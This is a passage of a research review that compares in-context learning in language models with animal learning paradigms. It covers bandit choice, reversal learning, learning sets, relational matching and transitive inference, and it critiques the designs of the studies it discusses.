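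| Attempts in the prompt | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Attempts made without any record of earlier ones | −32.5 |
| Attempts accumulated over earlier rounds | −42.2 |
| The same accumulated attempts, shuffled | −38.6 |
| Attempts at a different task | −43.0 |
| Random valid actions | −68.2 |

Shuffling did not hurt performance, from which the researchers conclude that the model picks out useful actions regardless of their order rather than following attempts step by step. This is only weak evidence against chaining, because the accumulated attempts were hardly better than attempts at a different task, which left little benefit for shuffling to remove. The negative averages also mean that the model often failed badly, since ScienceWorld gives large penalties for serious mistakes, and a model that has not learned a task cannot show whether it has learned the steps in order.

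Another problem is that the tasks are familiar. A model has learned in training that one picks up a cup before pouring from it, so it can put shuffled steps back in order without learning anything from the prompt. The same applies to the programs. Shuffling their lines did not change the average score, and neither did adding a random token that stopped the code from running, presumably because the model could already write Python and needed the examples only to identify the task.

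A better test of chaining would use a sequence that the model could not have learned in training. The experimenter could invent six buttons and reward the model only for pressing four of them in a particular order. One prompt would show successful attempts in the right order, and the other would show the same presses shuffled, with the same rewards. The model would then have to produce the series one press at a time. Some tests would start partway through the series, at a point where the next press depends on the order, so that the model could not succeed by copying the whole line.

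### Whether the two sides conflict

Kwon and colleagues conclude that in-context reinforcement learning is better understood as ordinary in-context learning with a reward field attached. They compare their results with the finding that random labels barely reduced accuracy. But random rewards, like random labels, are a weak test when the model can already do the task. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the choice of tasks and from who does the selecting:

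| | Monea and colleagues | Song and colleagues | Kwon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could training supply the answer? | Not with arbitrary labels | In part | Largely |
| What selects the good attempts? | Mostly the harness | The model | The model |
| Main score | Accuracy on new queries | Best attempt so far | Average attempt |
| Without reward | No gain with arbitrary labels | Smaller gain | Nearly the same gain |

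Song's and Kwon's teams both used ScienceWorld but got conflicting results. Removing the reward hurt performance in one study and not in the other. The teams used different models and different controls, with Song's team replacing the rewards with zeros and Kwon's leaving them out. Song's instructions also told the model when to explore and when to aim for a higher score. Testing Song's model and instructions with flipped and absent rewards would show which of these differences matters.

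Kwon's negative result is also limited in scope. The open models had 4 to 9 billion weights, and the others were small or mid-range commercial models, such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. None was known to exceed 100 billion weights. The study also left out models trained specifically to use rewards in context, and it provides little evidence about cases in which the reward favours something the model would not otherwise do. Those cases matter most for operant conditioning. A rat has no prior inclination to press a lever 30 times an hour, and its behaviour changes because the food depends on pressing the lever.

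### Choosing between arbitrary options

Bandit tasks avoid the problem of familiar answers. A player chooses repeatedly between slot machines, or "arms", that pay out at different unknown rates. If the machines have random names and the experimenter assigns the payout rates at random, neither training nor imitation can favour the better machine. A model that chooses it more often than chance must therefore have used the rewards.

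The main studies date from 2024 and used models that are now old. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, tested Claude 1.2 on pairs of slot machines named with random letters. In one version, a win added one point and a loss subtracted one. The two machines in a pair won either 90% and 60% of the time or 40% and 10%, so choosing at random would earn an average of 0.3 points less per turn than always choosing the better machine. After 40 turns of seeing only the payout of the machine it chose, the model was earning 0.07 points less per turn than the better machine would have given.

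The researchers then fitted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the choices, with separate learning rates for outcomes that were better and worse than expected. In a task with four pairs of machines, the rates were 0.86 for better outcomes and 0.08 for worse ones, so the model's estimate moved most of the way to a better-than-expected outcome but hardly changed after a worse one. People in the same task showed a milder version of this asymmetry. In the model, the asymmetry reversed for the machine it had not chosen, where worse-than-expected outcomes changed the estimate more than better ones.

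The most relevant result for operant conditioning came from prompts that described some turns as "someone else played". The model learned from those payouts too, but a single learning rate for good and bad news fitted best for those turns. Only the player differed between the two kinds of turn, so the model treated the consequences of its own choices differently from consequences it had only observed, as people do.

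The asymmetry may be partly an artefact of the fitted rule. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, showed that an unbiased learner can appear biased. An ideal statistical learner changes its estimates less as evidence accumulates, so it switches between options less often than the standard rule predicts. When researchers fit that rule with two fixed learning rates, the reduced switching looks like a stronger response to good news than to bad. The asymmetry also need not be a mistake, because it appeared in small transformers that Schubert's team trained to earn as much as possible in these tasks.

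*Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) tests whether models learn how much an option pays or only how it compares with the option shown beside it. Suppose that machine A pays about $20 and always appears beside a machine that pays $25, while machine B pays about $15 and always appears beside one that pays $10. When A and B are first offered together, a learner that stored the amounts will prefer A, but one that stored only the comparisons may prefer B, because B usually paid more than the machine beside it.

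Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, played five such tasks. They chose the best-paying option 75% of the time during training, when most choices were between two machines. Adding sentences that compared the payouts raised this rate to 82% but lowered accuracy on new combinations from 77% to 73%. With these sentences, the models in one task preferred the option with the higher relative value 93% of the time, compared with 63% for a player who maximised income. People have a similar bias. The prompt listed the payouts of both machines on every turn, so the models could have learned the same values without choosing anything. The results are therefore evidence of learning from reward, but not specifically of learning from the consequences of their own choices.

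### Weak exploration

An operant learner has to try an act to discover its consequence, and early models were bad at this. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (2024), Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues gave GPT-4 five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. With a basic prompt and 500 turns, GPT-4 never chose the best button again after the early turns in more than 60% of runs. A few unlucky results were enough to make it abandon the button. It behaved much like a "greedy" algorithm, which always picks the option with the best average so far.

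Only one of the tested combinations of model and prompt explored well. It used GPT-4 with a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a table of each button's average payout in place of the raw history. Without the table, it failed. As in Monea's experiments, the model succeeded when the harness did part of the task, in this case summarizing the history.

Later studies found the same tendency in newer models. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models not explicitly told to explore often committed early to a worse option. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), training models on bandit tasks improved their results, but the paper questions whether a better average score means a model has learned a robust way to explore.

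According to *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all five models tested, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, outscored people in the Iowa Gambling Task, in which players choose between decks of cards with different wins and losses. The models' fitted learning rates were also higher than people's. But the experiment is famous, so the models may have learned from their training text which decks are bad.

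*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) shows that DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 can learn from reward in the prompt, but with limits. When one of two options was clearly better and the models' answers were nearly deterministic, they chose the better option 95 to 98% of the time. When the two options paid equally, people divided their choices evenly, but the models almost always started with the option listed first and then stayed with it. An early win encouraged them to stay, and they switched after only 3 to 9% of losses. Making their answers more random increased switching but reduced how often they chose the better option, to 65% in Gemini's case.

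These models learned from reward in the sense that they preferred the better-rewarded option when the difference in rewards was clear. They responded much less to the absence of reward, which fits with Monea's experiments, where wrong guesses persisted, and Kwon's, where low-scoring programs did. Such a learner does well while the best option stays the same, but reversal learning requires it to give up a choice that used to be rewarded.

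## Can models reverse a learned choice, and do they get better at learning new problems?

In reversal learning, an animal chooses between a rewarded option and an unrewarded one. Once it reliably picks the rewarded option, the experimenter switches the reward to the other option without warning. Models responded weakly to losses in the bandit studies, which suggests they might be slow to adjust to such a switch.

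### Discriminations, reversals and learning sets

In concurrent discrimination, part of Thomas's level 5, an animal learns several choices at the same time without confusing them. *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reports that monkeys do better when they finish one problem before starting the next. Mixed problems can interfere with each other, and they leave more time for forgetting.

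In serial reversal, the experimenter swaps which option is rewarded each time the animal masters the current arrangement. *Well-developed spatial reversal learning abilities in harbor seals (Phoca vitulina)* describes the best possible performance as only one error after each swap. An animal could achieve this with a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, repeating a choice that brought a reward and changing after one that did not.

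Learning sets involve new problems instead of swaps. In 1949 Harry Harlow published an experiment in which monkeys solved 344 problems, each with a new pair of objects and food under one of them. On the first trial of a problem a monkey can only guess, but the outcome reveals which object has the food, even if the guess was wrong. Accuracy on the second trial shows how well the monkey uses a single outcome, and a rise in that accuracy across problems shows that it has learned how to learn. Harlow's monkeys averaged 52% on the second trial of the first eight problems and over 90% on the last 112. Thomas still places learning sets below concepts, because the first choice on a new problem is always a guess.

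Psychologists hoped to compare species better with these two tests than by how fast animals learn a single problem. Erdsack, Dehnhardt and Hanke (2022), in *Serial visual reversal learning in harbor seals (Phoca vitulina)*, note that researchers have used improvement over repeated reversals as a measure of flexibility. For learning sets, the differences in eyesight mentioned earlier spoiled the comparison. Thomas recounts that Warren, the psychologist who suggested this comparison in 1965, gave it up for this reason in 1974.

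Animals can also reach similar scores by learning in different ways. Woodard and Bitterman found in *Further studies of reversal learning with singly presented stimuli* that pigeons and goldfish both improved over a series of reversals. The pigeons became quicker to hold back from the unrewarded colour, while the goldfish responded faster to the rewarded one. *Reversal Learning in Rats (Rattus norvegicus) and Pigeons (Columba livia)* describes pigeons that had one reversal in the middle of every session. They began to switch too early and then kept returning to the old choice, which suggests that they relied more on the time or the trial number than on the latest outcomes.

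### Why wins and losses need separate scores

In Harlow's task, about half of the first guesses win and half lose, so:

> second-trial accuracy = ½ × win-stay rate + ½ × lose-shift rate

A learner that stays after 95% of wins but shifts after only 20% of losses scores 57.5%, barely better than guessing. A high win-stay rate is not evidence of learning from reward, because a learner that never changes its choice has a perfect win-stay rate and a lose-shift rate of zero.

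According to Medin, monkeys new to learning-set problems usually do better after a first-trial win, while experienced monkeys do better after a loss. Monkeys can also learn to leave an object that has just brought food. In experiments with two trials per problem, the hardest rule for them to learn was win-stay, or choosing the rewarded object again, which is hard to explain if reward simply strengthens the act before it.

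Shifting after every loss is the right policy only when outcomes are certain. Suppose that the better option pays 80% of the time and the worse one 20%. A loss is then four times as likely from the worse option, so each loss cuts the odds that the current option is the better one to a quarter:

> odds after a loss = odds before × 0.2 / 0.8

A player who is 90% sure of having the better option should still be 69% sure after one loss, and should stay. After two losses in a row, the player should be only 36% sure, and should shift. This calculation leaves out the possibility that the options have swapped in the meantime, which makes shifting somewhat more attractive.

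Der-Avakian, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of conserved frontal neurophysiological markers of cognitive flexibility*, tested 54 people and 11 rats with these payout rates and swapped the options after eight correct choices in a row. In both species, the individuals who more often left the better option after a loss completed fewer reversals, so frequent switching is not the same as flexibility. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, describes a related difference between species. When red paid on 70% of trials and green on the other 30%, rhesus monkeys tended to keep choosing red, which is right 70% of the time. Goldfish typically chose red on a random 70% of trials, which is right only 58% of the time.

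### Noisy reversals in recent models

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested three models on a noisy reversal task. On each of 250 turns, the model chose planet E or planet V and won or lost 100 coins. The models saw all earlier choices and outcomes in the prompt, were told that the better planet might change, and had to answer with a single letter.

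The task had three hidden states. In the first, E won 80% of the time and V 20%; in the second, both won 50%; and in the third, E won 20% and V 80%. A state ended when at least seven of the last ten choices were the target planet, normally the better one, or after 16 turns. The states came in the same order on the fixed schedule, while either of the other two states could come next on the random schedule. Each model played 200 times on each schedule.

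All three models repeated a winning choice more than 93% of the time, but they differed greatly after losses:

| Player | Schedule | Shifted after a loss | Turns spent on the old choice | Expected coins lost after a change | Wins in 250 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Fixed | 3.5% | 19.6 | 812 | 84 |
| | Random | 3.8% | 27.4 | 460 | 118 |
| Gemini-3 Flash | Fixed | 23.5% | 7.2 | 403 | 126 |
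| | Random | 21.0% | 10.1 | 317 | 136 |
| GPT-5.2 | Fixed | 24.1% | 7.3 | 459 | 120 |
| | Random | 20.9% | 10.9 | 369 | 131 |
| People | Reference data | 49.5% | 2.9 | 354 | 137 |

A player who guessed at random would win 125 times on average, because the two planets' chances add up to 100% in every state. DeepSeek won only 84 times on the fixed schedule, where it kept choosing the old planet for most of the time that the other one was better. GPT-5.2 also did slightly worse than guessing on that schedule. Slow learners are at a disadvantage in this task, because a state ends soon after the player finds the better planet but otherwise lasts the full 16 turns.

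Wang and colleagues conclude that the random schedule made the models more persistent, even though it reduced their losses. The way they counted persistence could explain at least part of this. No state lasts more than 16 turns, so DeepSeek's average persistence of 19.6 and 27.4 turns must include turns from later states, when the old choice may have been right again. On the random schedule, the game can also go from "E is better" to "both are equal" and back to "E is better". The paper's definition then counts staying with E as persistence, although it is the correct choice. About a quarter of the periods counted on the random schedule would follow this pattern, and none on the fixed schedule, so the fixed schedule gives the clearer measure.

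The low lose-shift rates also don't show a fault by themselves, because they count losses on both planets, and staying is often right after a loss on the better one. On the random schedule, Gemini shifted less than half as often as people did, but lost fewer coins after a change and won about as often. This comparison is rough because the human data come from a task that the paper labels only "Task 2". The evidence of rigidity is strong for DeepSeek and weaker for the other two models.

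To look for causes, the researchers fitted learning rules with separate rates for wins and losses. DeepSeek's learning rate after a loss was about 0.03, so its estimates hardly changed. Gemini's rate was about 0.25 after both wins and losses, but it almost always chose the planet with the higher estimate. When the rule also let each outcome change the estimate for the planet not chosen, Gemini's rate for losses dropped to about 40% of its rate for wins. Whether Gemini appears to neglect losses therefore depends on which rule is fitted.

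### Relearning each item or inferring the swap

If several choices reverse together, a learner can relearn them one at a time or infer from one error that they have all changed. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, tested this with four made-up words, such as "baf" and "teq", presented in mixed order. For each word, the correct response, "left" or "right", earned money. Then, without warning, the correct response switched for all four words.

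Before the swap, the task is close to concurrent discrimination. On the first trial after the swap, accuracy fell far below 50%, so the models had learned the earlier responses and were still giving them. This is evidence that models can learn at least four choices at the same time from reward.

The next trial used a word that the model had not seen since the swap. A model that had inferred the swap would answer correctly, while one that relearned each word separately would still give the old, wrong response. The open models averaged 45%, close to what guessing would give. Word-by-word relearning predicts a score near zero, so one error did affect the responses to other words. It may have made the models less sure of everything, or led them to try the other side.

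Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on the trial after a single error was significantly above chance. Only 16.2% of the open models' sessions qualified. The share was higher for larger models, higher again for commercial models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and highest for people. In the qualifying sessions, accuracy on that trial recovered to about 80% in models and over 90% in people. Zeng and Wang treat this similarity as a sign of a shared mechanism, but they selected the sessions for high accuracy on that trial, so a sharp recovery was guaranteed.

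Further training on similar sequences raised the share of sessions with inference to 76.1%. This is in-weights learning, not learning from the prompt. Such training does not always work. Centaur, a model meant to simulate participants in psychology experiments, was trained on data that included a task with repeated reversals. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on a task with a single reversal after 50 turns and found only a weak effect, with no sign of reversal in some runs.

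### Agents whose tools stop working

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, studied a more practical kind of reversal. Four models worked as agents on scheduling tasks with three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at a time. The working group changed without notice, and tools in the other groups then returned a failure message. Ye also copied each session partway through and continued it in three ways. In one, the working group stayed the same, as a control for other effects of a longer session.

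The table shows the share of turns on which each agent completed its task after the sessions split:

| Model | No change | Return to a group that worked earlier | Change to a group that had never worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

All four agents did better when the task returned to an earlier group than when it changed to a new one. A new group requires exploration, but after a return an agent only has to go back to a choice that already worked in the same session.

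GPT-5.5 did best here but poorly on Ye's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, which multiplies together the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. It scored 0.27 after a return to the earlier group and 0.28 when nothing changed, so the change did not cause the low score. GPT-5.5 usually called tools from several groups at once, which wastes calls but ensures that one of them works. Switching did lower DeepSeek's score, from 0.82 without a change to 0.41 after a return.

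Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. This win-stay, lose-shift rule suits the task because the outcomes are not noisy. With the instruction, GPT-5.5's average set-shifting accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's nearly doubled, from 0.38 to 0.74, but the scores of the two weaker models hardly changed. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could therefore follow the rule when told to, but had not adopted it from the outcomes alone.

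### A-not-B errors and card sorting

Earlier tests drew on psychological research with infants and adults. Infants of about 8 to 12 months make the A-not-B error. After finding a toy in box A several times, they look there again even when they have just watched someone put it in box B. In *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) gave four open models up to 25 two-choice questions whose answer was always A, followed by one whose answer was B. Llama 3 8B's accuracy in arithmetic fell from 36% with ordinary examples to 6% with examples whose answer was always A. Llama 3 70B's accuracy fell only from 28% to 24%.

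Both models already scored below the 50% expected from guessing, so something besides the repeated answer was causing errors. The test also doesn't reverse anything the model learned, since every question is new and A was the correct answer each time. It is closer to Liu's prompts with eight "cat" labels, where repeating the label may be a reasonable inference.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test is closer to reversal learning. A person sorts cards by a rule such as colour or shape, is told only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. Kennedy and Nowak (2024), in *Cognitive Flexibility of Large Language Models*, found that some models could do each task in a separate prompt but failed to switch between tasks within a single prompt, while others switched easily. In a 2025 test, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*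 reported more errors from keeping to the old rule than errors of other kinds. This result alone does not show rigidity, because the first choice after an unannounced change will normally follow the old rule.

### Learning sets within a prompt

To form a learning set, a model has to get better at new problems. Improvement over repeated attempts at one problem, as in Song's experiments, does not count. In *Meta-in-context learning in large language models*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early language model, several problems in one prompt. They call improvement from one problem to the next meta-in-context learning.

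In one experiment, GPT-3 played ten turns in each of five casinos. Every casino had a new pair of slot machines named with random letters, so knowing which machine was better in one casino didn't help in the next. GPT-3's losses from choosing the worse machine shrank as it played in more casinos. After four casinos, it did about as well as a rule that always picks the machine with the best average so far.

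Some of this improvement came from more accurate expectations about new problems. Before the first casino, GPT-3 predicted an average payout of 545 points, whereas the machines' true average was zero. By the end, its prediction was 6.5. In a second experiment, it predicted points on straight lines that all sloped downwards. At first it predicted rising lines, but after two problems it predicted falling ones.

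Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that GPT-3's strategy also changed, because it came to choose the machine with the higher estimated payout more consistently. But better expectations alone could have made it more consistent, even if its strategy stayed the same. The difference between a payout of 4 and one of −7 looks negligible to a player expecting hundreds of points, but large to one expecting payouts near zero.

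### Better strategy or better expectations

Psychologists have had the same argument about monkeys. One explanation of Harlow's result is that the monkeys learned a rule such as win-stay, lose-shift. Medin proposed instead that getting food on earlier problems taught them to expect more reward from objects in general, including the wrong one. They would then attend to the objects rather than their positions, so a small difference between two objects could decide their choice. A computer simulation of the theory reproduced typical learning-set curves without any abstract rule.

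A transfer test can separate the two explanations by changing the problems while keeping the rule that solves them. Win-stay, lose-shift works both for repeated reversals of one pair and for a series of new pairs. Chimpanzees trained on repeated reversals immediately did well on new pairs, as they would if they had learned the rule. Monkeys benefited much less, so their improvement on reversals probably depended more on that particular kind of problem.

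The same test would work for language models, with accuracy on the second trial of each new problem as the measure. The prompt would contain a series of practice problems before the test problems:

| Practice problems | Test problems | A better strategy predicts | Better expectations about payouts predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pairs paying 0 or 1 point | New pairs paying 500 or 600 points | The improvement remains | The improvement shrinks or disappears |
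| Repeated reversals of one pair | New pairs with the same payouts | Improvement | Improvement |
| New pairs with two trials each, in which the reward moves to the other option for the second trial | Ordinary new pairs with the same payouts | Accuracy falls below 50% at first | Improvement |

The test in the last row reverses the rule but keeps the payouts the same, so it can distinguish a learned strategy from familiarity with the payouts. A model could make the same choices by following the rule "shift after a win, stay after a loss" or by predicting that rewards move, so the test can't separate those two explanations.

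The experimenter would also need each model's accuracy on the first problem. Harlow's monkeys started at 52%. A language model's training data may have included descriptions of win-stay, lose-shift. If the model scores 95% on the second trial of its first problem, it learned the strategy in training and has almost nothing left to learn from the prompt.

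## Can models learn relations and logical rules from examples?

From level 6 up, Thomas gives credit only for a correct first response to a new example. To get credit, a model must apply what it learned from the prompt to items that the prompt did not contain.

### Relations and logical connectives

Same-different is a relative class concept, like oddity, so it belongs at level 6. Two cups are the same, and a cup and a shoe are different, but a single cup is neither.

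Levels 7 and 8 join concepts with logical connectives. In the table, A means "the items in the first pair are the same" and B means "the items in the second pair are the same".

| First pair | Second pair | A and B | A or B | If A, then B | A if and only if B | Do the pairs share a relation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup, cup | Lock, lock | True | True | True | True | Yes |
| Cup, cup | Lock, ball | False | True | False | False | No |
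| Cup, shoe | Lock, lock | False | True | True | False | No |
| Cup, shoe | Lock, ball | False | False | True | True | Yes |

Only the biconditional, "if and only if", agrees with the last column in every row. Judging whether two pairs share the relation "same" or "different" therefore means applying a biconditional. Psychologists call this task relational matching.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, represent relational matching as a circuit of three gates. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. Two gates each compare the items in one pair, and the third compares their outputs. When items can differ only in one yes-or-no feature, each gate computes a biconditional (one input is true if and only if the other is), so the whole task is a biconditional between two biconditionals.

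However, an animal may pass without having reached level 8, because the truth table describes the right answers, not the rule the animal follows. In the usual version, the animal sees a sample pair and chooses between a pair of identical items and a pair of different ones. It could succeed with two level 7 rules, "if the sample items are the same, choose the same pair" and "if the sample items are different, choose the different pair". It could also choose whichever pair looks about as varied as the sample.

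### Which animals match relations

Pigeons seem to judge how varied the icons in a display are. Zentall and colleagues describe pigeons that learned to peck one button for 16 identical icons and another for 16 different ones. The pigeons were right 71 to 79% of the time with new icons, so they hadn't only memorized the training displays. But their accuracy fell from 83% with 14 icons to 49% with two, because they responded "same" to two different icons.

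Entropy, a measure of variety, explains this mistake. A display of n different icons has an entropy of log₂ n, so 16 different icons have 4 bits, two different icons have 1 bit, and identical icons have 0. Two different icons are therefore closer in entropy to an identical display than to the 16 different icons in training. Baboons and about a fifth of college students made the same mistake. The other students usually responded "different" if any icon differed.

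The number of items mattered in relational matching too. Pigeons and baboons could match one display of 16 icons to another with the same relation. By 2008, only chimpanzees trained with symbols had clearly succeeded with two items per display. Three of them first learned to choose a heart for identical pairs and a diagonal line for different ones. They then matched new pairs without the symbols at least 80% of the time. The experimenters rewarded every choice in this test, right or wrong, so the rewards could not have taught the chimpanzees the rule.

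Young chimpanzees without symbol training could match single objects but could not match pairs by their relation. They did notice relations, since they handled a pair longer when its relation differed from the previous pair's. Symbols did not help every species, since macaques learned symbols for "same" and "different" and applied them to new pairs but remained at chance in relational matching.

Labels also help children. In a similar task, three-year-olds had to choose an object by its relative size and ignore an identical-looking object in the wrong position. They chose correctly 54% of the time with simple objects and 32% with detailed ones, but 84% when the experimenter called the three sizes "Daddy", "Mommy" and "Baby". Labels may let learners match relations as easily as they match objects.

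### Relational matching in vision-language models

An object-match lure is an identical-looking object in the wrong position, which attracts a learner that compares objects instead of relations. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) used such lures in *Matching Object or Relation?* to test vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Each prompt showed two sample images with an invented label such as "XXX". One sample might show a small, a large and a small circle, and the other a small, a large and a small triangle. The model then chose which of two further images was also an "XXX". The relational match had the same pattern in a new shape, while the object match reused objects from the samples in a different pattern. Each trial appeared with the two choices in both orders, so a preference for one position could not affect the average.

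GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the relational match every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose it 43% of the time and GPT-5.4-mini 32%, so both leaned towards the object match. When these two models reasoned step by step, their rates rose to 100% and 83%. Larger open models generally chose the relational match more often than smaller ones. In the Gemma 4 family, the rate rose from 26% in the smallest model to 100% in the largest. GPT-5.4's rate fell to 82.5% on a harder relation, equality of number.

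More objects made the task easier, as they did for pigeons and baboons. InternVL3 14B chose the relational match 10% of the time with two objects per image and 83% of the time with 20.

However, the main design allows a shortcut. The objects in each sample all have one shape, as do those in the relational match, but the object match mixes shapes. A model could therefore choose the image with a single shape and ignore the pattern of sizes and colours. One experiment added random variation to the sizes and colours but left the shapes alone. The rate fell from about 75% to 50% in Gemma 4 E4B, so that model must have been using sizes or colours at least in part. It fell only from about 100% to 92% in Gemma 4 26B, which may have used the shortcut or followed the pattern despite the variation. Making the object match by rearranging the objects from one sample would remove the shortcut.

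The prompt also never indicates whether "XXX" refers to the pattern or the objects, so Minegishi and colleagues treat the rate as a measure of bias, not accuracy. A model must learn from the prompt which pattern the label might refer to, but its preference for patterns over objects comes from training, which may have included many similar puzzles.

In the two larger Qwen3.5 models that the study examined in detail, early layers represented images with the same objects as similar, while later layers represented images with the same pattern as similar. In Gemma 4 26B, disabling the three attention heads that most favoured the relational match reduced the accuracy of direct answers to chance, but the model still scored 100% when it reasoned step by step. Describing the pattern in words therefore gave the model another way to reach the answer. This resembles how symbols helped chimpanzees and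 labels helped children, although the mechanisms may be quite different.

### Networks without attention

Relational tasks do not require attention heads. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), older and simpler networks that pass all their inputs through a series of layers without attention. The items were points on a plane. In a match-to-sample task, the network was given five points on a circle and had to pick the one closest to a sixth. In two oddity tasks, it had to find the one point out of six that lay outside a cluster in one task and off a line in the other.

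Given the same amount of computation, the MLPs made smaller errors than the transformers in the match-to-sample and cluster tasks, and slightly smaller errors in the line task. They also generalised better when the circle changed size or the odd point lay further away than in training. But none of the networks trained on points in clockwise order did well when the points came in random order, so what they learned was still narrow.

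These results weaken an old argument that simple networks cannot reason about relations. They also make success on such a task weaker evidence of a special mechanism for relations. In the cluster task, for example, a network only needs to find the point furthest from the centre. Sameness is also easy to compute, because the difference between two identical items is zero.

A simple network can nevertheless develop something like a rule. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned relational matching by ordinary training and generalised to new items. When researchers rotated the space of the units' activity, which amounts to measuring the same activity along different axes, they found variables that played the roles of the gates in the three-gate circuit, although no group of units corresponded directly to a gate.

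Both studies trained networks on the relational task itself, so the weights could store the method and the prompt had to supply only the items. A language model receives no such dedicated training before an experiment. The results therefore show what a network can learn to compute, but they don't establish what a language model will infer from a few examples.

### Transitive inference

In transitive inference, a learner combines relations it has met separately. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C. In the usual animal test, experimenters train an animal on four pairs (A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E), then offer it B and D together for the first time. They avoid testing A or E because A always brought a reward and E never did. Rats, pigeons, crows, monkeys and chimpanzees have all chosen B over D. Zentall and colleagues judge that differences in how often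 B and D were rewarded cannot explain all of these results.

Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, tested small transformers with seven images of handwritten characters, ranked from A to G. The models had to pick the higher-ranked of two characters, and were trained only on questions about neighbours in the ranking. To test in-weights learning, the researchers kept the ranking the same throughout training and made the rest of the prompt irrelevant. To test in-context learning, they used a new ranking in every prompt and listed all the neighbouring pairs with their answers.

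The in-weights model did better than chance on pairs at every distance, though it had trained only on neighbours. It was more accurate when the characters were further apart in the ranking (the symbolic distance effect) and when a pair included A or G. People and animals often show both effects.

The in-context model answered correctly on neighbouring pairs but showed no transitive inference. It beat chance on distant pairs only if they included A or G. Those pairs don't require inference, because A is always the higher item and G always the lower. The model had developed induction heads, which found the matching pair in the prompt and copied its answer, but this could not work for B and D because the prompt did not contain that pair.

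In-context learning can still be transitive. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in training, the in-context model learned to infer them, though it still showed no distance effect. Without those pairs, copying worked perfectly during training, so training did not require the model to learn anything else.

A model that Geerts and colleagues trained on a different task, linear regression, also made transitive inferences in context without further training. Each training prompt contained examples of a new linear relationship between inputs and outputs, and the model had to predict another output. Its transitive inferences showed the distance effect and the advantage for end items. The model had not developed induction heads.

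The reason is probably that a linear rule gives each item a score. To make every neighbouring pair differ by 1, the simplest scores for the seven characters are:

| Character | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

B's score is then 2 higher than D's, and A's is 6 higher than G's, although neither pair appeared in the examples. A small error in the scores is less likely to reverse a larger difference, which explains the distance effect.

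Geerts and colleagues also tested seven large language models on rankings of familiar things, allowing only "yes" or "no" answers. Some rankings matched the real world, such as whale above dolphin above goldfish, while others reversed or shuffled the order. Every model except the smallest answered better when asked to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. The difference was largest when the ranking contradicted the real world, so that the models had to rely on the prompt.

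It is less clear that the number line taught the models to infer. A circular order has no highest or lowest item, so the circle instruction is misleading and may have caused part of the difference by making the models perform worse. Training could also have taught the models that size is transitive. The small transformers could not use such knowledge, because their prompts never named the relation.

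### Relational structure inside language models

Researchers can use invented names to test whether a model depends on what it knows about particular items. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models two facts about three people or things, such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol". They then asked the models about relationships that the prompt did not state, such as the one between Alice and Carol. The 14 versions of the task included family trees, rankings and networks of biological interactions.

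Models with more than about ten billion weights usually inferred the missing relationships. They did equally well when random three-letter strings replaced the names, so they cannot have memorised these particular families. But they had already learned in training that a daughter's daughter is a granddaughter, so they were applying a familiar relation to new names rather than learning a relation from examples.

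To examine how the models stored the facts, the researchers also ran a second prompt in which Daisy has a daughter Eve and Eve has a daughter Fiona. They then replaced the model's internal state at the first "Beth" in the original prompt with its state at "Eve" from the second. The model now treated Eve as Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. If the transferred state had recorded that Eve's mother is Daisy, the model should still have connected Eve with Daisy. The model had therefore stored the role of "middle person in the family" separately from the name that filled it.

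The models mostly stored separate links between pairs of items and combined them when a question required it. They did not place all the items on a common scale. This suggests they make transitive inferences differently from the small transformers that had practised linear regression. Comparing positions on a scale gets easier as items get further apart, but combining links should get harder, because a longer chain has more places for an error. Qin and colleagues used only three items per prompt, so their results cannot show how accuracy changes with distance. Testing models on a ranking of seven invented names would show this.

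### Causal detectors and the rules "and" and "or"

Developmental psychologists use a causal detector, a machine that switches on when certain "active" objects are placed on it, to study how people learn logical rules. Under an "or" rule, any one active object switches the machine on, while an "and" rule requires all of them together. The learner must work out which objects are active and which rule applies.

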